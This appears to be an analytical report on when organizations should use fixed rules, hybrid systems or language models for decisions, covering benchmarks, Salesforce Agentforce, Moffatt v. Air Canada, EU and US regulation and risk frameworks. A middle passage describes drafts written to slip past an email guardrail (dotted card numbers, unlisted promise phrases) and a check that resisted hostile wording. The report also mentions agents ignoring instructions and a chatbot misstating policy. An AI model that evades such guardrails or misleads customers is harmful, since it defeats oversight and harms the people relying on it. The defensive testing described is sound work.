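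The form can also leave out important information. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina et al., 2026) describes an email system whose standard message format had no field for attachments. The software discarded them without reporting an error, so a customer's photo of a leak would have been lost before the model could use it.

The shop can avoid many of these errors by having the model extract less. The delivery date is already in the shop's order records, so the model only needs to identify the kettle's fault. Before deciding, the software can ask the customer, "Your kettle arrived 53 days ago and leaks. Is that right?" Customers can confirm these facts even if they can't easily check the refund rule.

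Some fields require most of the judgment in a decision. In the Australian decision table described earlier, one column records whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse. If a model fills in that column, it makes the judgment that determines the penalty, and the rules only look up the result. An organization that wants people or rules to make its decisions should have a person fill in fields like that.

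### Does the combination beat a model on its own?

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested fact extraction on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and a rule engine made the decision. For comparison, three models answered the same questions alone. Simpson, Kozak and Doake were presenting their own company's engine, so they had an interest in the result.

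| Cases | Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks whose rules combine several conditions (99 cases) | 96 right | 75 right | 88 right | 89 right |
| Six tasks, mostly about a single condition (850 cases) | 804 right | 796 right | 791 right | 506 right |

GPT-5.4's score of 506 is misleading because, with the standard prompt for these tasks, it answered "yes" to nearly everything on one of them. A simpler prompt raised its score on that task from 83 to 143 out of 154.

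The engine helped most on three tasks whose rules had several parts to combine. But the researchers had chosen those tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while adjusting the system. On the other six, which they picked at random, the advantage over Sonnet and Opus was small enough to be due to chance.

With a single condition, the engine has nothing to combine and returns the model's judgment unchanged. Of the hybrid's 49 errors, 46 were on the six random tasks, where Simpson and colleagues say accuracy depends on how well the model judges borderline cases. The engine also helped a stronger model less. On questions about hearsay, a type of evidence that courts often exclude, it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 77% to 90% but Opus's only from 83% to 86%.

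### Letting a model draft the rules

When a model drafts rules in advance, people can check its work once instead of checking every answer. The process that Simpson and colleagues describe goes like this:

1. A model reads the law or policy and writes rules in a restricted programming language, citing the passage behind each rule.
2. Software checks that the cited passages exist.
3. Experts write test cases with the outcomes they expect, including exceptions and borderline cases.
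4. The engine runs every case. If a rule gives the wrong outcome, the model gets a report of what failed and revises it.
5. The organization puts the rules into use once they pass, and keeps the tests to run again after any change.

From then on the engine applies the rules without the model. Simpson and colleagues guarantee that it runs the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. For that they rely mainly on the tests, and human review of the rules is optional. That seems too weak for a benefits decision, for example, because rules that leave out a forgotten exception still pass every test, as with the Australian table. An expert who reads each rule beside its source is more likely to notice the omission.

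The benchmark *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) gives an idea of what happens without any checking. It contains 6,232 questions on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Models received the relevant rules and the facts of each case, and either answered directly or translated everything into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A computer then ran the Prolog program. The table shows the best score among eight models on the hardest questions.

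| Hard questions | Best direct answer | Best answer through code |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax owed | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Calculating baggage fees | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Yes/no questions on tax | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Yes/no questions on housing law | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The calculation scores are percentages of correct answers. The others use macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on the two possible answers, so a model can't do well by always saying "yes". Each group has only 28 to 80 questions, so the margins of error are wide, around 15 points either way for the tax calculations. The code clearly helped with baggage fees, but there is no sign that it helps in general. The models are at least about a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

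The baggage result came from OpenAI's o3 model after it was shown example programs. Without examples, it scored 18.5 when it wrote code, about half its score when it answered directly. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so the examples probably contained much of the fee schedule as working code. If so, o3 was mostly reusing rules that already worked, which is also the purpose of checking rules in advance. But the tax law is the same in every case too, and there the examples lowered o3's score from 44.4 to 15.2.

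Dou and colleagues also looked at why the code was wrong in cases where three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In 42% to 52% of the failed tax calculations, the models used the right rule but got facts wrong, such as the taxpayer's filing status. More than 93% of the housing law failures came from using the wrong rule. Checking the rules in advance would therefore help a housing office more than a tax office, which would still need to check the facts of each case.

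Code had one safety advantage. A badly broken program doesn't run, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Models using code gave no answer more often than models answering directly, but in most of their failures, the program ran and gave a wrong result.

### Could the model just apply the rules itself?

A model that can read a policy may also be able to apply it, which would save the cost of building a rule system. This already works well for fairly simple policies. Simpson and colleagues gave three leading models 43 cases on the English-language requirement for British citizenship, and all three got every case right.

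Exceptions to exceptions caused more trouble. For one set of 68 cases, the researchers invented a law on spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need 500 flying hours and a licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flying hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

In code, someone meets the requirement if

(aged 60 or over AND not orbital) OR (1,000 hours or more) OR (500 hours or more AND a licence)

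A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person on all three tries, though GPT-5.4 got it right. Opus got seven of the 68 cases wrong. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten more times, and Opus was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote over repeated answers wouldn't have helped. When they then told it to evaluate each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20.

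A month later, with the same prompt and the same model name, Opus got 67 of the 68 right. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 cases on construction insurance in March and missed none in April. Sonnet fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues conclude that an organization can't certify a system based on one test if the supplier can change the model without notice.

The warning is sensible, but the same results weaken the argument that the engine is more accurate. By April, GPT-5.4 and both versions of Opus got every insurance case right. On 20 harder cases written to trip them up, the models got 18 to 20 right, and stronger models have come out since. The engine scored 100% throughout, but in the main tests its own rules served as the answer key, and it received the facts already sorted into fields, so it couldn't make extraction errors.

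The researchers also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did badly on a low reasoning setting. It had scored 7 out of 11 but scored 11 out of 11 on a rerun, and they think their test software probably caused the low score. A similar fault could explain part of the change between March and April.

The better argument for a rules engine is that the organization controls when the rules change. When the shop changes its refund period, someone edits one number, and the engine applies the new limit from that day on.

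### Checking an action before it happens

Many systems now take actions as well as answering questions. The email system that Grynets and colleagues studied, one of three prototypes they compared at the software company EPAM, works in five steps:

1. A model labels the incoming message and drafts a reply. If it isn't confident, it flags the message for a person.
2. A fixed table matches the label to a department.
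3. A guardrail, a filter for forbidden content, searches the draft for things like card numbers and unauthorized promises.
4. An authorization check permits the proposed action, blocks it or asks for a person's approval.
5. Separate software carries out the action if the check permits it.

The guardrail and the authorization check both follow fixed rules, but the guardrail was much less reliable. In a test on 29 drafts, its precision (the share of blocked drafts that broke a rule) was 0.733, and its recall (the share of rule-breaking drafts that it blocked) was 0.688. Together with the reported false-alarm rate, these figures imply that it blocked 11 of the 16 drafts that broke a rule and 4 of the 13 that didn't.

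The rules missed a card number written with dots between the digits, and a promise that began "I assure you", a phrase not on their list. They also blocked a harmless 16-digit order reference because it looked like a card number. Grynets and colleagues wrote many of the drafts to get past the rules, so the error rates on ordinary email could be quite different.

The authorization check has an easier task because it doesn't have to interpret language. It must block any action directed at a recipient outside the organization unless a person approves it. The researchers tested every combination of action, department and escalation flag, along with hostile wording in the drafts, and the check worked every time. It takes the recipient from the original email rather than from the model's proposal, so tricking the model can't change the recipient. If a database fails, the check blocks the action.

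The fixed table doesn't check the draft's text, so it can't catch a false statement. It would permit an internal message even if the message gave the wrong refund period. It also can't correct a wrong label. On 40 test emails, a small model chose the right label 89.7% of the time and a larger one 97.1%. Rewriting the label descriptions raised the small model's accuracy to 94.3% but lowered a mid-sized model's from 94.3% to 90.9%, so instructions that suit one model may not suit another.

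With the small model, the system also escalated 72.5% of the test emails to people. That may be acceptable for a cautious launch, but an organization that expects automation to reduce its staff's workload should measure the escalation rate before buying.

### Sending risky questions to a scripted answer

A router selects which kind of answer a question should get. GOV.UK Chat, for example, sorts questions by type before searching. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a reserve of vetted answers, built for an assistant that helps people explore a University of South Carolina archive on the civil rights movement.

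1. A language model drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. Software estimates the question's risk from keywords, and how confident the system can be in the draft.
3. If the risk is low and confidence is high, the user sees the draft.
4. Otherwise, a rule-based assistant takes over and gives an answer that experts have approved, with its sources.

The researchers used 50 factual questions to compare the hybrid with the rule-based assistant and several versions of a language model. The rule-based assistant scored highest, and the hybrid came second. Both also did well on ten questions that required interpretation.

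This is weak evidence for rules, because the researchers built the rule-based assistant from the same questions they used in the test, so it was looking up answers it already had. The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old. The scores measured how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer, so a correct three-sentence answer could score lower than a correct three-word one. A fairer test would include questions the experts hadn't anticipated, since those are the reason for adding a language model.

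Like any keyword search, the keyword step can miss a problem described in other words. A shop might treat "fire" and "shock" as signs of danger and send customers who use them a scripted safety warning. Someone who writes that the kettle "tingles when I touch it" has described a dangerous electrical fault without using either word. The keyword step would miss that message, but a decision model might recognize the danger.

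Vetted answers also take a lot of work to produce. For each interpretive question, Aydin and colleagues had three history graduate students write answers, a scholar combine them and another expert evaluate the result. The evaluator still called one short answer "far too short to be useful". A shop can write its safety warnings with less work, but it needs to pass risky questions to a person when it has no scripted answer.

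### Ten steps at 98%

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, just as they do over the claims in a long answer. Suppose a model handles each of ten steps correctly 98% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18 customers in 100 run into at least one error. Failures may not be independent. If they all fall on the same difficult cases, the success rate could be as high as 98%, and if no case ever has more than one, it is 80%. To get 99% of cases right with independent failures, the model would need to be about 99.9% reliable at every step.

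Replacing some of the steps with ordinary code is often easier. If code handles seven of the ten steps correctly, only the three left to the model can fail in this way, and the success rate rises to 0.98³, or about 94%. A wrong rule in the code would cancel the benefit.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, ran into this problem with Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users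 asked distracting questions.

Salesforce objected to this account. A spokesperson told The Information that the company was being more intentional about how it used language models and wasn't backing away from them. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) says that adding fixed logic "isn't a step back for AI". In Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the change was about gaining control. But he also said that models' ability to reason consistently "can waver" as processes become more complex, and that 90% consistency was "not okay" in finance or health care. Salesforce disputes that this was a loss of trust, but it largely agrees with the original account about what the models were doing wrong.

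Salesforce's solution was Agent Script, part of a new version of Agentforce that became generally available in February 2026. In the old version, according to Salesforce, a model chose every action, so the same request could lead to a different sequence of actions each time. An agent could also lose track of which steps a user had finished and go back to them. With Agent Script, designers write some instructions as fixed logic that runs as code, and others as prompts for the model to interpret.

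In Salesforce's example, a customer wants to transfer money between bank accounts. Fixed logic checks that the agent has both accounts and a valid amount, then checks the transfer limit and the balance. The model asks for missing details and explains the options if the amount is too high. Until every check passes, the software leaves the transfer off the list of actions the model can choose from, so the model can't choose it early. A prompt saying "always check the limit first" would depend on the model following it.

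Designers can still make mistakes with the fixed steps. Checks placed after the model's turn don't run if the agent shows the result of an action directly to the user. Steps placed before the model's turn can run several times for one message, so a step that writes to a customer's record might write to it twice. The software also keeps an action available after the model uses it, so the same transfer could go through again unless the script prevents it.

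A model usually still chooses which part of the script applies to a request. If a customer reports a payment they don't recognize and the model starts the transfer process, the fixed checks will confirm that both accounts are valid and the amount is within the limit, but nobody will investigate the payment.

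## Who is liable for a wrong answer, and what do regulators require?

If a wrong answer costs a customer money, the customer usually claims against the organization that gave it, whatever software produced it. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

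Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it acted negligently in making the statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. The ruling suggests that linking answers to official pages, as GOV.UK Chat and Alaska's AVA also do, may not be enough to protect an organization.

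Air Canada also argued, without giving reasons, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

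Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The tribunal seems to have set the damages C$10 too low, because the two fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36 but it used C$1,630.36. It also changed Moffatt's subtraction, which had been correct.

### What the ruling leaves open

The chatbot's reply in Moffatt v. Air Canada seems more likely to have been scripted or stored than generated, although the case is often cited as a warning about generative AI. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released. The decision doesn't settle the question, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

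The type of chatbot made no difference to the result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. An organization that replaces a language model with a script can still face the same claim, although it can check every scripted reply before launch.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind the courts. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but didn't explain how much testing would have been enough. This omission matters most for generative systems, because their owners can test thousands of answers and still expect some to be wrong.

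Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't provide a copy of them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether such terms could exclude liability. A company with records of careful testing and clear terms might win a similar case. Courts have also held users responsible by sanctioning lawyers for false citations.

### When do written rules count as AI?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to "AI systems". Under its definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An introductory note excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

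The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules written by people, such as a database filter that finds everyone who bought a product last month. The shop's refund rule seems to fit that exclusion. But the guidelines count expert systems as AI even when people wrote their rules, as with early medical programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by doctors.

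The difference may be that the database filter carries out one instruction, while the medical program combines several rules to reach a conclusion. If so, software that checks whether 53 days is less than 60 is probably not AI. A legal rule engine that works through exceptions to exceptions is harder to classify. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticized the draft guidelines for lacking "an obvious underlying logic", and the final version has the same problem.

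A July 2026 amendment to the Act confirmed that it covers some rule-based software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists expert systems among the types of AI that independent assessors can apply to check. It doesn't define the boundary between simple rules and expert systems.

Whether the Act covers simple statistical methods is also disputed. The guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, an old formula for estimating a probability from several factors. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Act covers the formula when a government uses it to decide who can get benefits. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

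Adding a language model removes most of the doubt about whether a system counts as an AI system. A hybrid system that uses a model only to extract facts is still an AI system, even if fixed rules make the decision. Search by meaning probably counts too, because it uses an embedding model trained on data. Keyword search is closer to a database filter, which is excluded.

Most AI systems have no duties under the Act. Chatbots generally have to tell users that they are talking to AI, and the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Those duties include managing risks, keeping logs and technical records, and having people oversee the system. The July 2026 change delayed them:

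| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment, credit and public benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
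| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

Other high-risk systems already in use before their starting date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

The Act's coverage is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. For example, the Act probably would not have covered the Robodebt program.

### Patient chatbots under EU medical-device law

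EU medical-device law starts with what software is for and addresses the technology later. In *Reaching the last mile* (2026), Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, a team of designers and legal scholars, worked through the design of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke at home.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to take their blood thinner in the morning, and their medical record lists noon. If the chatbot replies, "Your medical record lists noon," it only displays stored information and probably isn't a medical device. If it replies, "No, take it at noon," it corrects the patient's treatment, which may make it one.

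Devices fall into four classes by how much harm an error could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if an error could seriously damage someone's health, and Class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. The maker of a Class I device can certify it without outside review. Higher classes need clinical evidence, a quality management system and an independent assessor.

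The choice of system affects how difficult it is to produce that evidence:

| Design | Demonstrating that it is safe | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted flow | Clinicians can check every reply beforehand, but writers have to anticipate how patients phrase things | No, if it uses only if-then logic |
| RAG | Developers can trace answers to approved documents, but also have to validate the search | Yes |
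| Free generation | Nobody can check every answer beforehand, so it needs extensive testing | Yes |

A RAG chatbot called Prof. Valmed has Class IIb certification for supporting diagnosis and treatment decisions. Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative model certified at any level. They also cite a finding that none of 1,055 customized generative health chatbots had approval in the EU, the US or Australia as of September 2024, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts. Many of the chatbots' makers probably never applied, so the lack of approvals doesn't show that regulators would have rejected them.

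The case for RAG is a little weaker than it appears in the table. Marsfeldt and colleagues use "RAG" for systems that retrieve an approved answer and may then have a model reword it. Answers are easiest to trace when the model doesn't reword them, but a chatbot that works this way is really a search system.

A safety feature can change how a chatbot is regulated. Some recovery questionnaires ask about suicidal thoughts. If a patient reports them, a chatbot can reply with a standard message giving a helpline number without becoming a medical device, but if it automatically alerts a clinician, it probably becomes a Class IIb device. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that developers risk liability if they ignore such answers and extra regulation if they act on them. Developers shouldn't leave out an alert that could save a life just to avoid regulation, so they should budget for the higher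 class from the start.

These classifications are the researchers' interpretation, and regulators may disagree. The law may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical-device rules and change how the AI Act refers to them.

### Can a clinician check the recommendation?

In the US, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration explains them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month:

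1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's notes or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

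None of these conditions depends directly on whether the software uses rules or a language model. Even a program that only applies one fixed limit to a heart trace fails the first condition, so it is a device. A language model that suggests treatments from a patient's notes could meet all four.

The choice of system matters most for the fourth condition. According to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, the FDA now expects developers to explain the software's logic in plain language, identify its data sources and disclose its known limitations. The law firm thinks this will make the exemption harder to get for "black box" models, whose workings are hard to inspect.

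A decision table can meet this expectation fairly easily, because a doctor can read the row that produced the recommendation. A RAG system can show the guideline it cites, which helps if the doctor has time to read it. A model's own explanation is weaker evidence than either the row or the guideline.

Software can fail the fourth condition when time is short, even if its explanation is good. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doubts whether professionals can review the basis for time-critical advice, but hasn't defined "time-critical". The agency has relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software where only one option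 is "clinically appropriate", but it hasn't defined that term either.

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or their caregivers. The FDA applies its other policies to that software and chooses not to enforce device requirements for some of it. The distinction makes sense because most patients can't judge the basis for a treatment recommendation as a doctor can.

### Rights against automated decisions

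Rule systems that fall outside the AI Act must still comply with data-protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies to a decision table as much as to a language model. Refusing a refund for a kettle probably isn't significant enough, but stopping someone's unemployment payments is.

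An organization can make such decisions automatically if a law authorizes it, a contract with the person requires it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every result without looking. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

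People can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision. In a 2025 case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a customer had been refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to know how the company had used their data to reach the result, and that giving them a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.

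A rule system can meet this duty well if it records each step. Its explanation to a customer could read, "Your kettle arrived 53 days ago, the limit is 30 days, and we have no record of a fault." The customer can then see that the shop has overlooked the leak. A hybrid system can give the same explanation, but it should include the facts the model extracted. A language model that decides alone can write an equally clear explanation, but nobody can be sure that the explanation gives the real reason.

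Canada's federal directive, the basis for the impact questionnaire described earlier, covers rule-based systems more explicitly by listing them among the techniques it applies to. It also requires departments to explain how and why they reached a decision.

### New York's bill on chatbots posing as professionals

New York State's bill S7263 would also cover scripted chatbots, but it isn't law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) lists it as in the Senate Rules Committee, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) dates its move there to June 5, 2026. If it doesn't pass before this year's legislative session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

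An earlier version would have barred chatbots from giving substantive advice reserved for licensed professionals and would have let users sue over harmful answers, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that it went "far beyond impersonation" and left courts to guess which information was lawful.

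*An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a New York State Senate bill that senators narrowed in May 2026, would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot pose as a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, in a way that would be illegal for a person. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A wrong answer alone wouldn't break this rule, but a chatbot that posed as a lawyer could break it even if its advice was correct.

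The bill defines a chatbot as any software that simulates human-like conversation, so a scripted flow could qualify. Its operator would have to tell users that they were dealing with an "artificial intelligence chatbot", even if the software were only a decision tree. That notice wouldn't protect an operator whose chatbot posed as a professional.

The organization that runs the chatbot would be responsible, not a supplier that licenses the technology to it. The original bill also applied to government entities, but the amended definition of an operator no longer mentions them, so the bill might not cover a city chatbot like MyCity.

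## How can an organization match the system to the severity of an error?

The laws in the previous section set duties for some systems, but they rarely specify which kind of system an organization should choose. Safety engineers have long decided how reliable equipment must be based on the harm its failure could cause. Consultants, publishers and software companies now offer guides on when to use generative AI, but some of these guides don't cover harm.

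### Frameworks that start from harm

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of a harm on one side and its severity on the other. An organization places each possible error in a cell, and the cell determines what precautions it must take. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the same two factors and leaves the manufacturer to decide which combinations are acceptable.

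Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses the likelihood and severity of harm to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. Its *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) suggests that software can recommend products without human involvement, because customers can ignore a bad recommendation. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* says organizations can also consider whether the harm is reversible.

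A risk matrix can mislead if the organization rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) then gets the same score as a trivial error that happens all the time (5 × 1).

Safety engineers start from the harm they can tolerate and calculate how often a protective system may fail. If a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once a year without protection, and its owner can accept this happening once in 500 years, the emergency shut-off may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to work. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in 10 uses, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. The boiler's limit of one failure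 in 500 uses falls in level 2, which covers limits between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

A 5% error rate doesn't qualify a chatbot for level 1, because the standard's numbers apply only to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out, as the software company itemis explains. A mistake in a specification or a program has no comparable failure rate, since it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The standard therefore also requires stricter design and testing methods, and more independent reviewers, at higher levels. An organization can't claim a safety level for its chatbot based on a test score, but it can copy the practice of requiring more scrutiny where an error would do more harm.

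The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, much more general, and under revision. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but doesn't specify how much risk organizations should accept. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organizations estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact and then decide whether to go ahead. NIST wants them to stop if a system presents catastrophic risks.

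Canada comes closest to basing design requirements on the severity of an error. As it stood in 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let software make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower impact levels. At the two higher levels, a person had to make the final decision, and a department's deputy head or the Treasury Board had to approve the system.

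In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, which assigns the level, a project can get up to 169 risk points, but only 52 of them measure its impact. A project with the maximum impact score and no other points would get 31%, which is Level II. Severity alone therefore can't take a project to Level III, although any project that serious would probably score points elsewhere too. Departments that don't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that hasn't investigated its system's effects may get a lower level than one that has.

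### Guides that start from the task

Gartner's *When Not to Use Generative AI* sorts uses by type, rating generative AI as highly useful for conversational interfaces and hardly useful for forecasting or planning. This puts a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours in the same category as one that gives drug doses, although a wrong dose could do far more harm. Gartner also says that generative AI may be a poor fit if its risks are unacceptable and can't be reduced, and suggests trying simpler techniques first, including rules.

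Google Cloud's *When to use generative AI or traditional AI* bases the choice on the task, the available training data and how quickly the organization wants to launch. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI* bases it on the form of the data and whether the task calls for a prediction or new content. By that test, predicting a patient's risk of heart disease and predicting whether a subscriber will cancel are the same kind of problem. Neither guide considers hand-written rules.

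In *The Gen AI Playbook for Organizations*, Anand and Wu (2025) classify tasks by how serious an error would be and what kind of knowledge the task needs. When errors would be minor and the knowledge is in documents, generative AI can do the work, such as drafting replies about refund policies. When errors would be serious, as with contracts, a person has to check its drafts. People still make the decisions that depend on experience and where a mistake would be serious, such as hiring an executive.

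This is the most useful of the guides, but it depends on judging the severity of an error correctly, which is harder than it looks. Anand and Wu first give assigning hospital beds as an example of a low-risk task, then later list it among tasks where small mistakes could have serious consequences. They also rate screening job applications as low-risk because overlooking a marginal candidate does little harm. It does little harm to the employer, but the candidate may miss out on a job, and the EU treats AI in employment as high-risk. Organizations should consider the harm to everyone an error affects.

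| Framework | Does it rank by severity? | What the ranking decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Yes | Whether a medical device's risks are acceptable |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, through the risk reduction needed | How reliable a safety function must be |
| NIST | Yes, without fixed levels | Whether to go ahead, and which risks to tackle first |
| Treasury Board of Canada | Yes, among other factors | Who makes the final decision and who approves the system |
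| PDPC | Yes | How closely people supervise |
| Anand and Wu | Yes, with type of knowledge | Whether generative AI works alone or with people |
| Gartner | Mainly by task, with a separate check for unacceptable risk | Which technique to use |
| Google Cloud | No, by task, data and speed | Generative or traditional AI |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | No, by task and data | Generative or predictive AI |

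### Calculating the loss per question

An organization can compare systems by estimating the average loss per question:

L = a × e × s × C + (1 − a) × R

Here, a is the answer rate, e is the share of answers that are wrong, s is the share of wrong answers that people act on, C is the average cost of acting on one, and R is the cost of handing a question to a person. The first part of the formula is the cost of errors, and the second is the cost of handovers.

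In an invented example, a scripted system answers 60% of questions and gets 1% of its answers wrong, while a RAG system answers 88% and gets 5% wrong. Each question a system can't answer is handed over at a cost of £5. People act on half the wrong answers, and each time they do, it costs £C. The average loss per question, in pounds, is then 0.003C + 2.0 for the scripted system and 0.022C + 0.6 for the RAG system.

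| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Scripted system | RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £2.06 | £1.04 |
| £74 | £2.22 | £2.23 |
| £500 | £3.50 | £11.60 |

The scripted system is cheaper once C exceeds about £74. If the RAG system's error rate were 2% rather than 5%, the break-even point would rise to about £241. If instead someone forgot to update a rule and the scripted system's error rate rose from 1% to 8%, RAG would be cheaper no matter how much an error cost.

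With the original error rates, the break-even point is always about 15 times the cost of a handover. The organization therefore only needs to judge whether a typical error does more harm than 15 handovers, not estimate C exactly. It does need a realistic value for R. If no staff are available, R is the harm from getting no answer, which may be as high as C for someone about to miss an appeal deadline.

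The example uses the same s for both systems, which may favor RAG, because a customer may be more likely to act on a fluent answer about their own kettle than on a general reply from a menu.

An organization can also reduce C by limiting what the system can do. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents begins with assessing risks and limiting the agents' powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026). If a refund agent needs a person's approval to pay out more than £50, no single wrong payment it makes on its own can cost the shop more than that.

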